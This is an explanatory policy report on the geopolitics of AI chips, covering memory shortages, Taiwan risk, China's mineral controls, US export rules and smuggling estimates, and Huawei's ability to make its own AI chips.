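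Memory seems to be the main limit on how many AI chips the world makes, while power and local opposition affect where and when companies can switch them on. Customers are financing memory factories, which they would have little reason to do if power were the tighter limit for everyone. Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

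The shortage somewhat reduces the money allies lose by cooperating. In December 2024, just before new American controls closed the Chinese market, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China, worth about $1.4 billion. American customers soon bought the memory that Chinese customers no longer could. A South Korean firm that can sell all its output elsewhere loses less by refusing to sell to China than ASML does.

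### What would happen if Taiwan stopped shipping?

Taiwan is the most important supplier of AI chips and the place where a war between China and the United States is most likely to begin. A war or blockade could stop its factories. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or about 9.6% of global output (reproduced in Insurance Journal, 2026). The losses would extend beyond AI to almost everything that contains a chip.

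Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated in an October 2026 study that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. He traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and used them to model a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies. The study is summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

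The tables are useful because a country imports many chips inside other products. Suppose that $100 worth of cars contains $10 of Taiwanese chips, bought directly, and $20 of electronic modules from Malaysia, half of whose value is Taiwanese chips. Trade figures would show only the first $10, but the carmaker depends on $20 worth. If A is the table of what each industry needs directly for a dollar of output, then A² gives the needs of its suppliers and A³ those of their suppliers. In the standard method the total is:

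A + A² + A³ + …

Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, used global input-output data to show that American dependence on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much larger than trade figures suggest. China's exposure to chips is high, probably because its factories put them into so much of the world's electronics.

The figure of 2.7 is a ratio, so it does not show how large either country's loss would be. Input-output tables also measure trade in money, but a missing chip that costs a few dollars can stop a car production line. The standard method assumes that nobody changes suppliers or redesigns a product. Many tables are old and lump different chips together. An earlier Bloomberg study of a war over Taiwan, described in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, used 2018 trade data and industry categories such as "computer,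 electronics and optical products", which are too broad to separate AI processors from washing machine chips.

For frontier AI alone, losing Taiwan's chips could hurt the United States more than China. Chips that American companies already own would keep working, but their stock would almost stop growing. If it would otherwise have grown to 2.5 times its size in a year, in line with recent sales, a year without new chips would leave them with only 40% of the computing power they had expected. China would also lose new Taiwanese-made chips, including those it rents abroad or smuggles in, but it could still make some of its own. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, argues that cutting off Chinese production would be hard without bombing the factories. That may be too confident, since those factories need foreign machines, parts and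 maintenance.

A war would therefore probably damage China's economy more than America's, but it could still narrow the American lead in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on the island to make a business case for stability, at home and in Beijing. Lawfare raises the problem that, although many people have thought China would not attack Taiwan while it needed Taiwanese chips, the more American controls cut China off from the best of those chips, the less access it has to lose.

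### China's hold on minerals

China's main means of retaliation is its control of minerals. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's output of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), so its advantage lies more in processing than in deposits. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths required to make semiconductors and supplies just over 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials.

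In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. That October it added five more and, for the first time, extended its rules to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, a kind of rule the United States had long used for chips.

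After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, that autumn, China suspended the October measures and the December 2024 ban for a year. It kept the April licence requirements. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) says these still cover dysprosium and terbium, two metals used in high-performance magnets.

China's export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was suspended until 27 November 2026. The United States announced new chip restrictions earlier that month and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, so NDTV called the deadline a test of China's resolve. Three days before it, the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, which avoided an immediate confrontation but left China able to restore the ban within weeks. It had already extended the pause on the October rare-earth controls to 10 January, the day the wider trade truce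 expires. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington policy institute, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military users.

China may have leverage at other points in the supply chain. Miller names circuit boards, optical links for AI servers and gases for Taiwan's chip factories. Miller and Carl Jackson estimate in *No Gas, No Chips* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that a $5 billion industry in specialty gases and chemicals supports a $1 trillion chip industry. One of these gases contains tungsten, and China controls its tungsten exports. *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) found that chipmakers could still get the gas in July 2026, but that approving a new supplier takes 18 to 24 months.

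The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that the United States is disproportionately exposed to foreign suppliers of processed materials, especially Chinese ones, and that China generally depends less on foreign suppliers. This is compatible with Carey's result, because Carey measured exposure to a shortage of chips and the Virginia study covers the materials that go into them.

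The Chinese government can order its own exporters to stop without asking an ally, which gives it one advantage over Washington. But Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that chip controls will outlast China's leverage over rare earths, and the time needed to replace each supply supports him. When the war in Ukraine disrupted neon supplies in 2022, chipmakers recycled the gas, used their stocks and found ways to need less, according to RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Other countries have rare-earth deposits and can build refineries if they accept the cost and pollution. Washington has paid for mines and processing plants and believes its dependence is falling, though Miller reports that most analysts doubt it. A Chinese cut-off could still do real damage for at least the next year or two.

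## How does the United States restrict China's access to AI chips?

The United States requires exporters to get a licence before sending powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. It has changed the rules almost every year since October 2022, at first to close gaps that sellers and buyers had found, and later also to allow exports of some older chips. Chinese companies have meanwhile obtained a great deal of American computing power by smuggling chips and renting others abroad.

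### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes the speeds comparable. Nvidia's A100, for example, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 4,992, which is above the main threshold of 4,800.

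| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times as high |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | About half |

TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its memory is larger and faster. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. The speed of generating text often depends on memory, so the H20 is better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

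### Closing the gaps, 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had the same TPP as its best chips, the A100 and H100, but slower links between chips. It could sell these in China without a licence. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s.

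The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) removed the test based on the speed of a chip's links to other chips, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also set lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. The Bureau said the 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

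Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip, to stay under the exact limits in the new rule. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below a second threshold of 2,400, at which mid-range chips could need a licence. Because the chip is large, at about 814 square millimetres, its performance density was only 2.9 (2,368 divided by 814), below the limit of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's imports of H20s at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents. Each H20 counts as 15% of an H100, so that is about 1.5 million chips.

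In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security targeted what Chinese factories need to make their own AI chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the Bureau's controls on chipmaking machines and added one on high-bandwidth memory. The rule applied to some foreign products made with American technology, which matters because South Korean firms make most of this memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the rule's aims as delaying advanced AI in China and impairing the growth of a Chinese chip industry, which are much broader goals than denying China a military advantage.

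A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the best chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips some of them could import. It also controlled the unreleased weights of certain advanced models. One purpose was to stop China from using third countries to get what it could not buy directly. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which came 18 months later.

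### Reopening the Chinese market

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the limits on direct sales to China by requiring a licence for the H20 chip, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, and Epoch AI notes that sales did not resume.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. Until then officials had applied a "presumption of denial", meaning that they would normally refuse applications. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists two chips that qualify, the H200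 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Officials seem to have set the new threshold to admit these existing chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to meet the rules already in force.

Under the rule, exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from them. A company may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorised users from using the chips remotely.

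The Bureau said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That goal is far easier to meet than delaying Chinese AI, because China could add many chips and still have fewer than the United States.

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licensing records public. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates these approvals from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms it links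 to the Chinese military.

The approved chips did not necessarily reach China. Reuters could not establish how many companies had shipped, and Nvidia said it had received some licences but had since stopped shipping H200s to China. If every approved chip had been an H200 and had reached China, the total would have been 879,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into the country through 2025.

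### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the total in two ways. For one estimate, they tracked chips leaving the legal supply chain. They added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which means multiplying by four. The multiplier would be only 1.25 if 80% were detected, and ten if 10% were. The guess draws on detection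 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling.

The other estimate started from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The two estimates should agree, because every smuggled chip must both leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer. Their central values were 530,000 and 700,000.

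The agreement between the two calculations is only moderately reassuring, because both depend on guesses with wide margins and draw on some of the same press reports. Two cases also account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. An estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the newsletter ChinaTalk adds little independent evidence, because it builds on an earlier study by a Washington think tank that Epoch AI also used. The low end of the range still seems fairly secure, since it requires little more smuggling than investigators have already alleged.

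In the larger of the two cases, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. They allege that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, in April and May 2025.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 do not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Even so, the case has raised doubts about enforcement. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was criticised because his department had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the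 Entity List. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Bureau relies heavily on sellers to check their customers, even though sellers lose the sale if they find a problem.

### Shell companies

A blacklist names specific companies, so a listed company can found or buy another one and order through it. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to firms that listed companies own. In November 2025 it suspended this rule for a year, as part of the truce in which China paused its controls on rare earths (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China's control over minerals therefore helped to weaken the enforcement of American chip controls. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers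 Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists an extension of the suspension in November 2026.

The rules on AI chips are stricter than the general blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore cannot buy H100s unless the exporter has a licence. To get around this, a buyer has to hide who owns it or use an independent middleman. The House committee wrote that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries, a phrase that does not accuse them of actual smuggling.

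### Rented chips

Instead of importing a chip, a Chinese company can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as American controls tightened, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Singh cites, expected remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and perhaps a third a year later.

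The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this practice in November 2026. Reports date the rule differently because officials announced it on the 15th and filed it for public inspection on the 16th. It took effect on the 19th, when the Federal Register published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aimed to prevent Chinese and other restricted users from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries.

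Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for approved companies.

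The control on renting requires anyone who supplies chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, to get a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. If they ran at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two-thirds of what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train R1. The threshold allows experiments and the training of small models, but rules out anything close to a frontier training run.

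The limit covers the chips in one data centre or in several that share work. Under the rule as the law firms describe it, a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be inconvenient for training a large model, but less so for running many copies of a trained one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

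Enforcement will depend on records that data centres keep about their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter must treat a data centre's refusal to say who owns its customers as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Chips already installed can also become subject to the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already renting to them above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

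The government's legal authority over chip rental is uncertain. The Bureau claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because its rule that year covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which it would hardly have needed if it already had that power. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described these rentals as generally legal.

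### Licences for AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models for the first time. In a letter dated 12 June, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. They attribute the order to fears about the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and say that allied governments lost access without warning. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026).

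Fable's users send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as an export, because the Bureau had treated cloud computing as a service and had written that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it. The essay considers the counterargument that foreigners could use the answers to train other models, which is called distillation. But American software rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a finished program without a licence, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

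The November rule formally repealed the Biden administration's control on model weights, which nobody had enforced. The Commerce Department may still try to restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June. A company that runs the model on its own computers can easily comply by disconnecting its users, but a letter would do little to restrict a model whose weights are already on the internet.

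### Should the United States sell older chips to China?

Huang, the head of Nvidia, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. One common argument is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. These developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to other chips takes a lot of work. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they have more reason to do that work for Huawei, and their orders help pay for Huawei's next chip. Singh reports that most large Chinese technology companies still rely on CUDA for training, but that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei chips in 2027.

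However, Beijing can refuse the chips, as it did with the H20 in 2025 just after Washington had lifted its ban. If Beijing wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, it can let in enough Nvidia chips to cover a shortage and keep supporting Huawei. Dependence would also give Washington only limited leverage, since chips already in China would keep working after new sales stopped. Supporters of sales can answer that developers' habits are hard for any government to change, and the continued use of CUDA is some evidence for that.

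Sales to China also bring American companies money for research. China spent $18 billion on H20s, which would pay for a great deal of research. This argument for selling to China is weaker while memory is scarce, because Nvidia could put the same memory into chips for other customers and lose little revenue. The January rule is meant to protect buyers in the United States from such a shortage, but it does not similarly protect buyers in allied countries. If supply catches up with demand, the revenue from China will matter more.

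The main argument against selling the chips is that Chinese developers say they lack computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total at the end of 2025, the total was about two million, and 879,000 H200s would have increased it by more than 40%. Opponents also object to arming a military rival, and point to the approved buyers on the Pentagon's list. The rule forbids military uses, but American officials cannot easily check how a company in China uses its chips.

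Supporters of sales reply that China will get the chips anyway, and that a licensed chip at least has a known buyer. Groves reasoned similarly in 1943, when he let a small uranium order go to the Soviet Union, hoping to follow it. There is some evidence that legal sales displace smuggling, since black-market demand in China seemed to fall when Washington lifted its ban on the H20. But smugglers increasingly deal in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are well above the January threshold, and buyers who want those may not settle for an H200. Smuggling also costs more and exposes suppliers to prosecution.

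The case against large sales looks stronger while memory is scarce, because the benefits to American companies are small and several hundred thousand H200s would be a large addition to China's computing power. The case for selling would improve if chips became plentiful, or if Chinese factories could supply similar ones in large numbers.

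## How much computing power does China have, and can it make its own chips?

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the United States has more than seven-tenths. China makes its own AI chips, but Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main problem now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Later in the decade, the weakness of its processors will increasingly limit it too.

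### Five per cent or ten?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI traced chips through customs records and estimated that 72% of the computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

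Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. The ownership estimate includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers had bought, but not smuggled chips or those of smaller Chinese designers. The world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 5% is about one million. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling would add 660,000, and the smaller designers would add about 200,000, based on sales figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* That brings the total to about 1.9 million, or between 9% and 10% of the world's stock, close to the customs figure. The match may be partly luck, because the smuggling estimate is so uncertain.

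Customs records can reveal some smuggling. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records don't show who uses a chip once it is installed, and neither of Epoch AI's estimates of China's share includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This is a serious gap because, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

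Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk included rented chips in a count he made in the spring of 2026.

| Source of China's chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

His colleague Nick Corvino checked the total in ChinaTalk's *A Demand-Side Analysis* by estimating how many chips China's AI services and training runs need, which came to 558,000. He assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. But he thought the true share could be from 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The 20% assumption is also hard to reconcile with Chinese developers' complaints of a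 severe shortage, unless many chips belong to owners who make little use of them. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) gives this explanation some support, listing the inefficient allocation of AI chips among the wasteful parts of China's industrial policy.

A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.9 million above.

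China's stock has grown since then. Later in 2026, the Institute for Progress put it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"). In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power and that those fit for frontier training came to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about six million. But the world's stock has grown quickly too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so even six million would be at most 14% of the world's total by the end of the year.

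All these estimates could be too low. Federal Reserve staff treat Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems, and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

### What Huawei will make in 2026

Huawei designs its Ascend chips but depends on other companies to make them. SMIC, China's leading chip factory, makes most of the new processors, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?* gives a central estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, based on how much memory Huawei could obtain.

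| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips therefore have no HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads the user's request, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. It saves its HBM for chips used in the stage when the model writes the answer, because memory speed matters more there. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of how many use smuggled HBM is highly speculative, since it inferred the number from unusual jumps in distributors' revenue.

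Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million, or 3.9 each. Nvidia would therefore make about four times as many chips, each with more than six times the arithmetic speed, for 26 times the total computing power. The Institute for Progress expected even less from Huawei, putting its 2026 output at 1–2% of American production, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute.

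### Why memory is the limit now

One way to see what limits Huawei is to write its output as

computing power = usable HBM × computing power per gigabyte of HBM

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls took effect. Huawei used much of this in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, apart from any smuggled foreign stacks. The next table compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone.

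| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026, but CXMT is expanding quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia's processors will also improve faster than Huawei's, so each extra gigabyte will bring Huawei less computing power relative to Nvidia. On these numbers, weak processors would be almost as large a handicap as memory by 2028. Huawei would then be making around one million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

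Huawei does better on memory speed than on arithmetic. Its 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's if Epoch AI counted memory speed instead. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. This makes Huawei more competitive in running models than in training them, at least on paper.

### Making processors without EUV

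SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to expose its most detailed layers several times, lining up each exposure almost exactly with the previous one. A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one, so the factory produces fewer wafers and each wafer takes longer to finish. SMIC's best process also fits fewer transistors into a square millimetre, 113 million compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistor density to stay at about half of TSMC's through 2030.

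The extra steps also create more defects. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of chips of area A that have none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Defects therefore ruin a greater share of large chips than of small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of phone chips of 137 square millimetres usable would leave only 12% of AI chips of 800 square millimetres usable. Huawei reduced the size of the processor dies in its Ascend chips from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. At the same defect density, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that yields are 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90% for TSMC, though comparing yields means little unless the chips are similar in size.

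Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip. Its sources likened the effort to the Manhattan Project. A prototype can be many years from regular production. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a much simpler immersion machine in 2023, but according to Heffernan, no factory has ever used it. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

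Huawei's other plan is to stack two layers of processor, which it calls LogicFolding. China can still buy the tools for this fairly freely under export controls. But both layers must work, so a yield of 70% per layer becomes 49% for the pair, and a yield of 12% becomes just over 1%. Huawei is therefore starting with small phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips, made with a much finer process, in 2028.

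### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.77 Nvidia H100s, for a total of about 295 H100-equivalents. An Nvidia rack of 72 B200 chips provides about 180. Huawei thus gets 1.6 times the computing power from more than five times as many chips. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, the system is about half as cost-efficient as the equipment American companies can buy.

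Huawei's newer systems link up to 8,192 chips, but the chips cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, so engineers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. This is easier for models that use only a few of their parts for each token, because the parts can sit on different chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the largest systems work. Even if they work well, linking chips does not increase the supply of memory, and each chip still needs its own.

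Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and contains older Ascend chips with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI combined reports on the number of chips and how full the racks are with satellite pictures, and judged that a building was operating when its cooling fans were visibly turning.

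If Horinger's chips ran as efficiently as the 145,000 H100s in the earlier Grok 4 example, the site could do the same training run in about 180 days instead of 100, which would be slow but useful. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly 65% more than a cluster of real H100s uses per chip. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

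### Could China catch up sooner?

Heffernan thinks electricity will settle the contest, because in 2025 China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States. Cheap power does make chips like those at Horinger more practical. But he also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, so more power would not help. Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this kind of argument mistakes resources for useful capabilities. A power shortage in the United States could still narrow the gap. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 49 gigawatts short by 2028, and Nvidia's advantage in production would matter less if its customers could not power the chips.

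A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has since moved up the launch of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. The number of chips its customers can buy still depends largely on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The Institute for Progress forecasts that China's computing power will reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. Chinese-designed chips would provide the other three million or so, more than three times what Zakaria counted in the spring of 2026. Huawei's 2026 output would cover less than half of that increase, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to make one million a year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory before 2028. The forecast therefore seems to depend on foreign memory,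 many chips with slower memory, or rapid growth at Huawei's Chinese competitors.

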